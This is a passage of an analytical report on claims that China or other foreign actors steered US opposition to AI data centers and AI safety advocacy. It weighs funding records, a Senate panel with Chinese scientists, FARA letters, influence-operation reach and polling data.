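Lyman relied almost entirely on the sources in the first two rows and on articles the groups had published. Those sources can show that money moved and that people agree, but they would be very unlikely to show that someone was directing the groups, even if someone was. Finding no evidence of direction in them therefore doesn't rule it out.

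Timing would matter as much as content, as it did with the KGB's message to its officers in Denmark. An email from a Chinese official asking Code Pink for an article on Meta's data centers would be similarly strong evidence if it was dated before January 2026. In its July subpoena, the House Ways and Means Committee asks the People's Forum for its contracts and communications with foreign entities and its correspondence with Singham, Sundaram reports. The grand jury can also demand bank records. If there was foreign direction, these investigators are much more likely than any think tank to find it.

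### The interests of the two institutes

The Bitcoin Policy Institute has a stake in the outcome. It says in its paper that it has spent two years arguing that American leadership in computing infrastructure, including for AI, is a "bedrock condition" of national security. According to Domino Theory, its stated aims include policies that "support Bitcoin's growth". Companies that mine bitcoin already have the land and power connections that AI needs, and many are switching to AI, so a moratorium would hurt them. Bitcoin Park (2026), an industry newsletter, reports that five mining companies sold more than 32,000 bitcoin in the first quarter of 2026 to pay for AI data centers. One was Riot Platforms, where Lyman used to direct public policy.

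The American Energy Institute has long opposed the climate movement. In 2024 it accused a program that teaches judges about climate science of "corruptly influencing the courts", according to *American Energy Institute (AEI)*, a profile by DeSmog, a website hostile to such groups.

The two institutes' figures mostly match the tax filings and grant lists, and neither institute seems to have made its figures up. Their interests show more in what they leave out, such as the years a total covers, the purpose of a grant and how much the recipients raised from Americans.

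### Undisclosed money at home

Supporters of the AI industry also pay for political messages, and some of their methods are less open than a foundation's grant list. Build American AI is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described the nonprofit's plan for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in favor of federal rather than state regulation.

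In spring 2026 the reporter Taylor Lorenz revealed in WIRED that Build American AI was also behind payments to social media influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarizes the campaign. At first the influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines and personal productivity. Later, marketing agencies offered creators thousands of dollars per video to present China's progress in AI as a danger to jobs, privacy and national security. In the agencies' suggested scripts, creators would bring up the race with China while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused. The lifestyle posts sometimes carried an advertising label, but viewers could not always tell who had paid.

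The public evidence of direction is stronger for these videos than for any of the foundation grants, because a payer specified the message and paid by the piece. FARA does not apply, since no foreign principal is involved. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, treats both the videos and the theory of Chinese influence as part of a trend in which China has become an "all-purpose bogeyman" for people who don't want to slow down.

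Lyman's demand that the public see who funds and influences a campaign applies just as well to a paid video about Chinese AI. It also applies on the other side, where the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a left-leaning group, faces a House investigation over its own secret influencer program. Wyss has given the group about $278 million, coincidentally the same figure as for Singham's gifts. There is still a fair argument for treating domestic campaigns differently from a hostile government's secret ones, because Americans have a right to persuade each other and covert foreign persuasion is a much more serious threat.

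## AI safety advocates with foreign funders or colleagues

No company or research group appears to have publicly exposed a covert state operation that promoted warnings about catastrophic AI risk or called for AI safety rules. Among the Chinese accounts exposed in 2026, the tariff group that OpenAI banned came closest to the subject, but it accused the United States of seeking the power to make the rules. Chinese state media say something similar about American calls for AI safety.

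This absence is some evidence that Chinese accounts weren't promoting AI safety rules. OpenAI would have to obey many of the proposed rules, so it had good reason to publicize any such accounts it caught. But takedowns mostly catch people who post in bulk under false names. A state that wanted to influence AI safety policy might do better to cultivate a few respected scientists or donors, and no platform would notice.

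The accusation against safety advocates became much more prominent in September 2026, after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a widely read post about the company. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, reports that Elon Musk called the post a "psy-op" (psychological operation). The investor David Sacks said that China has no comparable "doomer" groups, and took this as a sign that someone had manufactured the American ones.

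China's political system better explains why the United States has protest groups against AI and China does not. Wang describes how the Chinese government has crushed independent organizations and imprisoned human rights lawyers since 2012. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned about surveillance and a planned national cyber identification system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Under this repression, China would have no protest groups against AI whether or not the American ones were sincere. China does have scientists who warn of catastrophe, and two of them spoke to an American senator in April.

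### The Senate panel

Bernie Sanders's panel on April 29, 2026, lasted about 75 minutes, and anyone could watch it live. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The other speakers were Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

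Xue is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he heads an institute on the international governance of AI. He chairs a national expert committee on AI governance under China's science ministry and is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng sits on the same committee and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Sanders read out both men's committee posts and added that Xue was a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, but did not mention Xue's State Council role.

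He should have mentioned Xue's post, because viewers could easily have taken Xue for an ordinary academic. But the post was already public. Ten months earlier, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) had described Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council. I-AIIG, the Tsinghua University institute Xue heads, also reported his part in the panel.

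Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* is a transcript of the event. Zeng argued that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from causing a catastrophe. He said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported a public statement against building it. He also cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to argue that a provably safe AI may be impossible. This stretches their theorems, which rule out a general method for settling every such question but not a proof that one particular system is safe. Zeng was more hopeful than Krueger and thought a superintelligence might be "super altruistic".

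Xue said international efforts to manage AI risk were fragmented. He attributed this to uncertainty about the risks, slow regulation and rivalry between the major powers. He proposed that American and Chinese scientists develop safety standards together, and that both countries help poorer ones gain access to AI.

The two Western professors made the most alarming statements. Krueger put the risk of human extinction or something equally bad at over 50 percent if nobody acts. Tegmark thought completely unregulated development had a well over 20 percent chance of ending civilization as we know it. Both had given similar warnings long before they shared a panel with Xue and Zeng. In 2023, Tegmark organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and Krueger initiated a statement on extinction risk that the heads of leading AI companies signed.

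In his paper for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, Sam Lyman claims that Xue used the panel to repeat an argument against American export controls. Xue's transcribed remarks contain no such argument. He had criticized the chip restrictions in a February 2025 interview with the state broadcaster CGTN. Lyman writes that the interview took place "less than three months" before the panel, but the panel was 14 months later, in April 2026. Xue's closest remark to the subject on the panel was that a world where only a few countries had the most powerful tools would be frightening. Neither he nor Zeng mentioned data centers.

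Lyman's evidence about state media is stronger. Zeng wrote an article for *China Daily* in 2022 that opposed "exclusive groups" in AI governance and borrowed one of Xi Jinping's slogans. Lyman counts at least six appearances by Xue in *China Daily* and the *Global Times* over two years. Both men are evidently willing to help present Chinese policy to foreigners. But a Chinese academic who advises the government on AI would probably appear in these outlets whatever he privately believed, so these appearances don't show whether his warnings are sincere.

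A different worry is that an American who agrees with Xue that AI should be safe may mean something rather different by "safe" than Xue's government does. When Sanders asked how China protects children's mental health, Xue soon moved on to rules meant to keep online information accurate and good for "social safety". Wang notes that Beijing counts ideological control as part of AI safety.

### Bessent's objection and the May agreement

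Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Domino Theory reported. In another post, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi, so could American and Chinese scientists with each other (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026).

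Bessent did not accuse anyone of deception, and his complaint about foreign nationals would apply equally to a British or Japanese expert. He does have a point about Xue, who advises a government with its own interests in the matter. A senator who invites such an adviser should tell the audience about the adviser's roles and listen skeptically, but senators can hear foreign advice without following it.

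About two weeks later, during Trump's visit to Beijing, the two governments agreed to set shared guardrails for advanced AI models, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). Bessent himself said the talks would cover best practices and ways to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (Geopolitechs' *What Did the Trump–Xi Summit Actually Achieve?*).

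The agreement was narrower than what the panelists wanted, since both countries can keep their models away from terrorists without slowing down. A defender of Bessent could add that American negotiators represent the United States, while Xue does not. Still, Lyman treats Xue's call for "safe zones" of cooperation as part of a Chinese influence campaign, and the Trump administration accepted a version of the same idea within three weeks. A person can therefore support such cooperation without serving Beijing.

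### The scientists' dialogues

Xue and Zeng belong to a fairly small circle of Chinese experts who discuss catastrophic risk with foreign colleagues. The best-known forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. Western participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent computer scientists to warn about AI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computing's highest honor, the Turing Award, has also taken part.

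In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and published a list of "red lines" for AI. For example, no AI system should help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. The red lines apply to Chinese developers as much as American ones. But they have no legal force, so a government loses nothing by letting its scientists sign them.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, is closer to the state. Its founders launched it in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris, and called it China's version of an AI safety institute. It mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, whereas the British and American institutes test companies' models for dangerous abilities. Singer and colleagues saw few signs that CnAISDA would take on regulatory or testing work at home.

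CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, several AI laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. They say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible, though the exact relationship is unclear.

There is a strong case that CnAISDA serves Chinese diplomacy. It gives China a voice among the world's safety institutes without limiting Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, think the government probably backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. One member, a center under the industry ministry, has little connection to AI and may be there to represent industrial development.

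The main evidence that the scientists mean what they say is that a small group of them began raising such concerns in the late 2010s, years before China had any use for a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Some of CnAISDA's members also test whether models would help people make dangerous chemicals, although the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear and the same institutions check for answers that would embarrass China. Raising these concerns is also not an easy way to win popularity at home. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), many people in China find warnings of an AI doomsday remote and distinctly Western.

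Both cases can be right, because a government may sponsor sincere scientists for diplomatic reasons. Singer and colleagues also describe ideas moving into China, whereas the accusers suppose they move out. Foreign summits and the 2023 extinction statement made AI safety respectable in China, and a speech by Xi suggests that CnAISDA's experts may now be influencing the leadership. Contact between American and Soviet scientists over missile defense may have worked similarly.

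### Senator Cruz's letter

The most formal accusation against an AI safety group concerned Britain. In November 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organizations were breaking FARA by trying to influence American AI policy. The committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) said that Europeans were trying to "hamstring" American AI development.

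The letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, is about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. GovAI was soon to host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute on how companies should manage the risks of advanced models. Cruz wrote that GovAI had commented on proposed American policies, spoken at a Senate forum and sent staff to lobby in Washington. He argued that it should register as a foreign agent, and asked for the department's records on GovAI by December 12. GovAI said it was aware of the request.

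Cruz's legal argument has some basis, since employees who lobby in Washington for a foreign nonprofit might well count as its agents. Cruz also anticipates the obvious defense, that GovAI does academic work, by noting in his letter that the exemption for scholarship does not cover political activity.

But the letter is unclear about who was supposedly acting for whom. Cruz calls GovAI a foreign principal and then says it should register, although FARA requires the agent to register. If he meant GovAI was an agent of the British government, he needed evidence that Britain had asked it to do something or largely paid for its work. He cites research collaborations and a shared conference, which show cooperation but no instructions. Much of his evidence comes from GovAI's own website and annual report, so GovAI was fairly open about its work in Washington.

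Cruz's party took over the Justice Department two months after he wrote, but Attorney General Bondi soon limited criminal FARA charges, which made a prosecution over a policy conference much less likely.

### Foreign donors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, is probably the most important foreign donor to AI safety. He gave about $51 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, which ranks him second in the field to Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

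Tallinn does more than give money to people who agree with him, because a board seat gives a donor a real means of directing a group. But he does this openly and has warned about AI for more than 15 years. Estonia is an American ally, and no one has shown that he acts for its government. His investments in AI companies are a better reason for scrutiny than his nationality.

Vitalik Buterin, the Russian-born Canadian who co-founded Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. In March 2026 he announced that he was no longer aligned with the institute because it had moved far from the technical plans it had first shown him (*Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026)). This suggests that he does not direct the institute, since a donor who did would not usually need to complain about it in public. His Russian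 birth is also poor evidence of loyalty to Moscow, since he publicly condemned the invasion of Ukraine.

Many critics of safety groups are more interested in the groups' American funding than in any foreign funding. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, ties the groups to backers of an American company, which is different from accusing them of working for China. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replies that industry insiders are promoting much of the talk of a "psyop", but concedes that many well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI.

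Some of that funding is hard to trace. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes AI safety political committees that receive money through a nonprofit, Public First Action. Such nonprofits generally do not have to name their donors. Nothing suggests that any of the donors are foreign, but voters cannot check this, and the groups could settle the question by publishing a list of donors.

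### Four tests for an individual advocate

A reader can ask four questions to find out whether an advocate is speaking for a foreign state. Here they are for the Senate panel's members, with China as the suspected state.

| Question | Xue and Zeng | Tegmark and Krueger |
|---|---|---|
| Is the affiliation disclosed? | Mostly; Sanders left out Xue's State Council post | Yes; they appeared openly with Chinese colleagues |
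| Do they ask the same restraint of China? | Yes, in the statement against superintelligence | Yes; Krueger wants Washington to ask Beijing to stop too |
| Have they said things unwelcome to Beijing? | Very little; Xue admitted "weaknesses and problems" in Chinese rules | Yes; a halt would conflict with China's plan to lead the world in AI |
| Did the position predate the contact? | Hard to apply, since both have advised their government for years | Yes, as far as the panel goes; both led public warnings in 2023 |

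Disclosure matters because it lets the audience discount what it hears. The Danes who read the 1981 newspaper appeal could not know that a KGB officer had helped to pay for it, whereas Sanders's viewers knew that two of the speakers worked in Beijing and advised on Chinese policy. But disclosure doesn't establish independence, since a registered lobbyist for the Chinese government would also pass this test.

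The question about equal restraint would have been useful in the Cold War, because it distinguishes the one-sided Krefeld Appeal from the American freeze proposal, which applied to both sides. The test is less decisive for the Chinese scientists, because Beijing might tolerate a call for worldwide restraint that it expected nobody to enforce. A scientist who made the same call in Chinese, to a Chinese audience, and asked for inspections of Chinese laboratories would be far more convincing.

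How much an advocate's silence reveals depends on where the advocate lives. After what happened to Lao Dongyan, a sincere Chinese scientist would probably avoid criticizing the government, just as a directed one would, so Xue's caution is almost no evidence either way. An American can criticize Beijing at little risk, so it means more when an American group stops doing so, as Code Pink did after Singham began to fund it. Anyone who uses this test also has to count criticism of the foreign government in an advocate's favor, and not dismiss it as cover, as the Danish tabloid did with the newspaper editor.

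If someone was already warning about AI in 2015, they did not get the idea from a Chinese colleague in 2026, but foreign money could still help them reach more people or gradually change what they say. It is worth comparing an advocate's demands before and after a grant or an invitation. If a group had always wanted inspections at home and in China, but dropped its demand for Chinese inspections soon after gaining a donor with ties to Beijing, an investigator would have good reason to ask for their correspondence.

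## Measuring reach and effect

The remaining two of the six questions are whether people outside an operation saw its messages and whether anyone changed a belief, a vote or a policy because of them. Accusers usually cite the number of posts or accounts, which measures only the operators' effort.

Views measure how often a post appeared on someone's screen. Surveys and experiments can detect a change of opinion, while a change of policy shows up in laws, permits and council votes. A post can get many views and persuade nobody, and opinion can shift without any change in policy. Researchers use "impact" loosely for several of these. EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, compared frameworks for assessing disinformation and found different terms for impact, including "effect" and "effectiveness".

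A large number of posts can get little response. DiResta reports that the six Chinese and Iranian networks Twitter removed before the 2022 midterms produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84 percent) got no likes. But one tweet drew 31,303 engagements, so an average can hide the one post that got a large response.

### The Breakout Scale

Researchers can rarely measure opinions while an operation is running. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* therefore proposes measuring how far the operation's messages travel. The examples below are invented.

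| Category | Definition | What it might look like for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Fake householders repost one another on X |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The fake householders also post on Facebook, where nobody responds |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Real residents and climate activists share the posts on X and Facebook |
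| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A newspaper quotes a fake householder as a local resident |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A senator reposts one of the comic strips |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | A county board cites the posts when it votes for a moratorium |

OpenAI put the tariff group in Category One because the activity stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. Most posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI also found no sign that any real account with a large following had repeated the false story about a ChatGPT data breach, or that the story had spread beyond X.

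OpenAI's report found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" for the data center group but did not grade it separately. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had rated the two campaigns 1 and 2. A 2 would fit the data center group, because its operators posted on several platforms, which is enough for Category Two even if nobody responds. OpenAI gave an earlier Chinese operation, "Nine-emdash Line", a 2 for the same reason.

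The finding of no breakout has one gap, which is activity on Facebook. The operators behind the data center campaign uploaded a work report that discussed Facebook groups, paid advertisements and testing which topics drew a response. OpenAI does not say whether they carried out this plan or how any Facebook posts performed. Meta could check, which would be worthwhile because many local campaigns organize in Facebook groups.

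The scale also suits some operations better than others. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works for operations that seek a mass audience but not for those that build relationships. Anthropic made a similar point in 2025, after finding a business that used its model, Claude, to run fake personas for paying clients.

### Russian accounts and American voters

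The best study of effect is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), which examines a Russian company that posed as Americans online. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the presidential election. They also collected the posts in each person's feed to check whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their minds more.

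Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one tweet from Russia's Internet Research Agency in the eight months before the 2016 election, but 1 percent of their survey respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposures. Strong Republicans, most of whom already favored Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

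People with more exposure did not meaningfully change their positions on eight issues, such as tariffs on China, nor did they come to see the candidates as further apart. For 17 of 18 such outcomes, the study ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a size usually considered small.

The best estimate was that the exposure lowered Trump's vote share by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. These figures apply to Twitter users, who made up about a fifth of American adults, so the effect on the whole electorate would have been much smaller. The top of the interval therefore can't be compared directly with Trump's margins in the three states that decided the election, each of which was less than 0.8 points.

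The study cannot prove that the Russian posts had no effect, because exposure to them was not randomized. It also covers only Twitter, not the hacking of Democratic emails.

Bail and colleagues (2020) had reached a similar result with Twitter users they surveyed in late 2017. According to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, they found no evidence that interacting with the agency's accounts substantially affected six political attitudes and behaviors. Eady and colleagues note that these data covered a single month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts. The paper on Russian holidays also cites a less reassuring working paper, which reports a correlation between contact from the agency's bots and later changes in the rate and tone of users' tweets.

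These studies make it less likely that a much smaller Chinese campaign changed American opinion, but people may be easier to persuade about an issue that is new to them. Most voters in 2016 had firm views about Trump and Hillary Clinton, while in early 2025 most had heard little or nothing about data centers in their own communities.

### Changing the subject

Propaganda may also work by changing what people talk about. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University describe their study of Storm-1516, the Russian operation that also invented stories about an Armenian data center. They followed 11 of its false stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife.

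The stories contained words, such as "Cartier", that people had almost never used about Zelenskyy. The researchers could therefore measure what share of X posts mentioning him also contained the new word before and after each story appeared. In the week after a story's release, that share averaged about 8 percent.

This is good evidence of reach, because the share beforehand was close to zero. But a count of words also includes people who mocked or debunked the story, and it doesn't show that anyone thought worse of Zelenskyy. Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be enough, since politicians may mistake it for public opinion. Some politicians have repeated the stories. Vice President JD Vance repeated one, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). That would put the story he repeated in Category Five.

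The method works much less well when an operation repeats complaints that real people already make. The fake householders wrote about electricity bills, as many real ones did, so most of their posts contained no word that distinguished them from real posts. The hashtag "capacityauction", which Linvill searched for, was an exception.

Post counts can also miss people who encounter a claim elsewhere. In October 2026, a Russia-linked video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

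### Persuasive AI with no readers

AI models have become very good at changing people's minds in experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarizes the research. In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a study of nearly 20,000 text conversations about policy, in which AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers. In another study, chatbots that talked with voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland had several times the effect of a typical political advertisement.

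An older set of seven studies, from 2023 to 2025, found AI only about as persuasive as people on average. The results depended heavily on the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and they read what the AI wrote, whereas an operator on X first has to get strangers' attention. The total effect of an operation depends on how many people it reaches and how much it changes each of them, and an experiment measures only the change. The operators behind the influence operation about data centers also used ChatGPT to make comic strips and short comments, which are very different from a conversation with a skilled debater.

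Tadepalli finds no evidence so far of large-scale AI persuasion outside experiments. This is informative but not conclusive, because a chatbot that persuaded people one at a time in private messages would leave little for researchers to find. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) likewise concludes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether they influence public opinion.

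### What the polls asked

Several pollsters have surveyed Americans about data centers more than once, and all found growing opposition. The series in Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) goes back furthest. Heatmap asked the same question four times in a year, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The widely quoted 12-point rise comes from the spring and summer surveys in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports a single Gallup poll.

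| Poll | Question | Percent opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research, registered voters | Data centers in their local area | 26 (March 2025), 52 (December), 65 (April 2026) |
| Change Research, registered voters | Data centers on property near their home | 40 (March 2025), 64 (December), 73–74 (April 2026) |
| Heatmap, registered voters | A new data center near where they live | 42 (August 2025), 51 (February 2026), 71 (May), 75 (August) |
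| Gallup, adults | A data center "in your area to support artificial intelligence"; no neutral answer | 71 (March 2026) |
| Annenberg, adult citizens | New data centers in their area; "neither" allowed | 49 (February–March 2026), 61 (June–July) |

Gallup and Annenberg were both polling in March 2026, but their figures for opposition differ by 22 points. Annenberg's neutral answer probably explains nearly all of the gap. In its spring survey, 49 percent were opposed and 21 percent were in favor. Among those who took a side, 70 percent were opposed, almost exactly Gallup's figure.

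Comparing polls with different answer options can exaggerate a change. In December 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that 42 percent of Pennsylvanians opposed data centers in their area, 34 percent supported them and 24 percent were neutral or had no opinion. By July 2026, Quinnipiac had found 74 percent opposed and 16 percent in favor, according to Food & Water Watch's *New Polling Finds Majority of Pennsylvanians Oppose Data Centers* (2026). Opposition appears to have risen 32 points, but among people who took a side it rose 27 points, from 55 to 82 percent.

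Poll results also depend on the location named in the question. In an April 2026 Change Research poll, 53 percent of voters opposed building data centers in the United States generally, 12 points fewer than opposed building them in their own area. Mentioning AI made little difference. A Politico poll found that only 53 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 33 percent of Trump's opposed data centers within three miles of their homes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

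Pollsters disagree about whether opposition to data centers reflects a wider fear of AI. Seb Wride of the polling company Public First told ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, that it reflects "growing concern about AI in general". Annenberg's surveys suggest otherwise, at least for the spring and summer of 2026. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, but the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed about the same, as did the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (68 percent). The surveys therefore show no shift toward AI regulation over those months that a foreign campaign could have caused.

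### When opinion changed

The posts that Linvill found date from January 2026, and OpenAI's data center group was active from late 2025 to early 2026. Local opposition in Change Research's surveys had already doubled by early December 2025. It rose by about three points a month both before and after that, with no visible jump when the posts appeared.

In Heatmap's series, by contrast, opposition rose by 9 points in the six months to February 2026 and then by 20 points in the three months to May. That jump is weak evidence that the January posts had an effect, because nobody engaged with them and there was plenty of other news that spring. In March, for instance, Sanders introduced the moratorium bill, and big technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to cover the energy costs of their data centers.

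Electricity prices fit the timing better. PJM runs the grid in 13 states, including Virginia and Pennsylvania, and customers there pay for its capacity auctions. The auction price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day in June 2025, between Change Research's first two surveys. The auction for 2027–28 reached the maximum allowed price of $333.44, The Next Web reports. Several of the January posts linked to local news about that auction, so the operators were reacting to a price that had already been reported.

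The share of voters who blamed data centers for rising electricity costs rose from 28 to 53 percent in the nine months to May 2026, according to TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*. But electricity bills may not be the main cause of opposition to data centers. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes polling in which people cared more about how a data center would affect life in their community than about electricity prices.

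Projects had also become more visible. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, some people named projects near them, including Musk's supercomputer in Memphis. Energy demand came up in nearly a third of the substantive written answers, months before the earliest known fake accounts were active. Open Chinese state media could also have contributed, since CGTN's October 2025 video came out during the long gap between two surveys, but nobody has shown that many Americans watched it.

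### An upper bound

A rough calculation shows how little the known accounts could explain. The numbers are illustrative and deliberately generous. Suppose that each of the 200 accounts X reported wrote 100 posts, and that each post got 50 views:

200 × 100 × 50 = 1 million views

Annenberg's 12-point rise equals about 31 million of the roughly 260 million American adults. If every view had turned a different person against data centers, the accounts would have caused about 3 percent of the rise.

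The real share was almost certainly far lower. Linvill found only two or three posts per account. Three posts each would have drawn 30,000 views, enough to explain 0.1 percent. Even with the full million views, the accounts would explain 0.03 percent if one view in a hundred changed a mind.

The answer depends heavily on the number of accounts. If all 200,000 accounts in the bot farm had posted about data centers at the same rate, their posts would have had a billion views, and changing one mind per 32 views would explain the whole rise. A politician who cites the 200,000 figure therefore exaggerates the possible effect a thousandfold.

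### Blocked projects and close votes

The opposition has changed policy. According to Axios, a House committee's letter cited an estimate that the opposition had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. Delayed projects may still go ahead. The Next Web counted protests in 42 states by July 2026 and more than 500 moratoriums by August. Governor Abbott says his new rules in Texas have stopped about 1,800 projects. These figures measure the strength of the opposition, not its causes.

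Abbott said on Fox News that China was trying to influence the debate but that this had nothing to do with his decision. He cited his constituents and a demand for power five times what the state could supply. Even if the Party for Socialism and Liberation had caused all ten local moratoriums that the Bitcoin Policy Institute lists, those ten would be about 2 percent of The Next Web's total.

Someone who suspects foreign influence can fairly object that national averages are the wrong measure. If a county board decides a billion-dollar project by four votes to three, an operation that changed one commissioner's mind would have changed the outcome. One repost by a famous person could also reach more people than the million views in the calculation. In the study by Eady and colleagues, most people came across Russian posts because an ordinary account they followed had retweeted them.

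This is possible, but a claim about a particular vote or repost needs its own evidence:

- **A repost:** X's records of which real accounts passed on a fake account's post, and how many people then saw it.
- **A local vote:** a false claim or unusual phrase that appears first in the operation's posts and later in residents' testimony or the board's stated reasons.
- **A paid organizer:** payment records, and a comparison with similar counties where nobody paid an organizer.
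- **A shift in opinion:** repeated surveys of the same people, combined with a record of what appeared in their feeds.

The best evidence would come from a case where an operation stopped for reasons unrelated to the debate. The paper on Russian holidays examined Trump's election odds on days when Russian operators posted less. Researchers could try the same with Chinese holidays, but 90 posts that nobody engaged with are far too few.

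## When sincere critics are called foreign agents

The Chinese accounts that OpenAI and X exposed had almost no audience, but the accusations of foreign influence reached a very large one because members of Congress, a cabinet secretary and the president made them. By September 2026 the president was writing about traitors and the Justice Department was warning of prison.

### The accusations in writing

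The three House Republicans who wrote to the FBI and White House advisers on June 4 said they had evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI. According to Gizmodo, they also claimed that China and others had "engaged in a coordinated effort to slow U.S. growth in AI development". They relied on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future. But *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) points out that neither report established direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign. OpenAI published its findings six days after the lawmakers wrote.

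Supporters of the request made the claim sound stronger or broader. TechNet, a technology industry group, wrote of "compelling evidence" that foreign actors were behind efforts to generate opposition. Power the Future said its own report had exposed environmental organizations, billionaire-backed donor networks and professional activists, none of which is a foreign state.

Senator Cotton was more generous to the critics in his letter of June 10, printed in full in *Cotton to DOJ* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). He accepted that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources and called for sensible regulation. But his examples also included a public panel on AI risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, and he asked the Justice Department for a full investigation "into these matters", which, read literally, includes the panel.

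In a letter on July 21, six more House Republicans asked the department to examine whether "any organizations" that lobby or campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). That wording is broad enough to cover American chip companies that lobby for permission to sell to China. By then accusers could cite OpenAI, and the six did so in a footnote, but they did not mention OpenAI's finding that hardly anyone had engaged with the posts.

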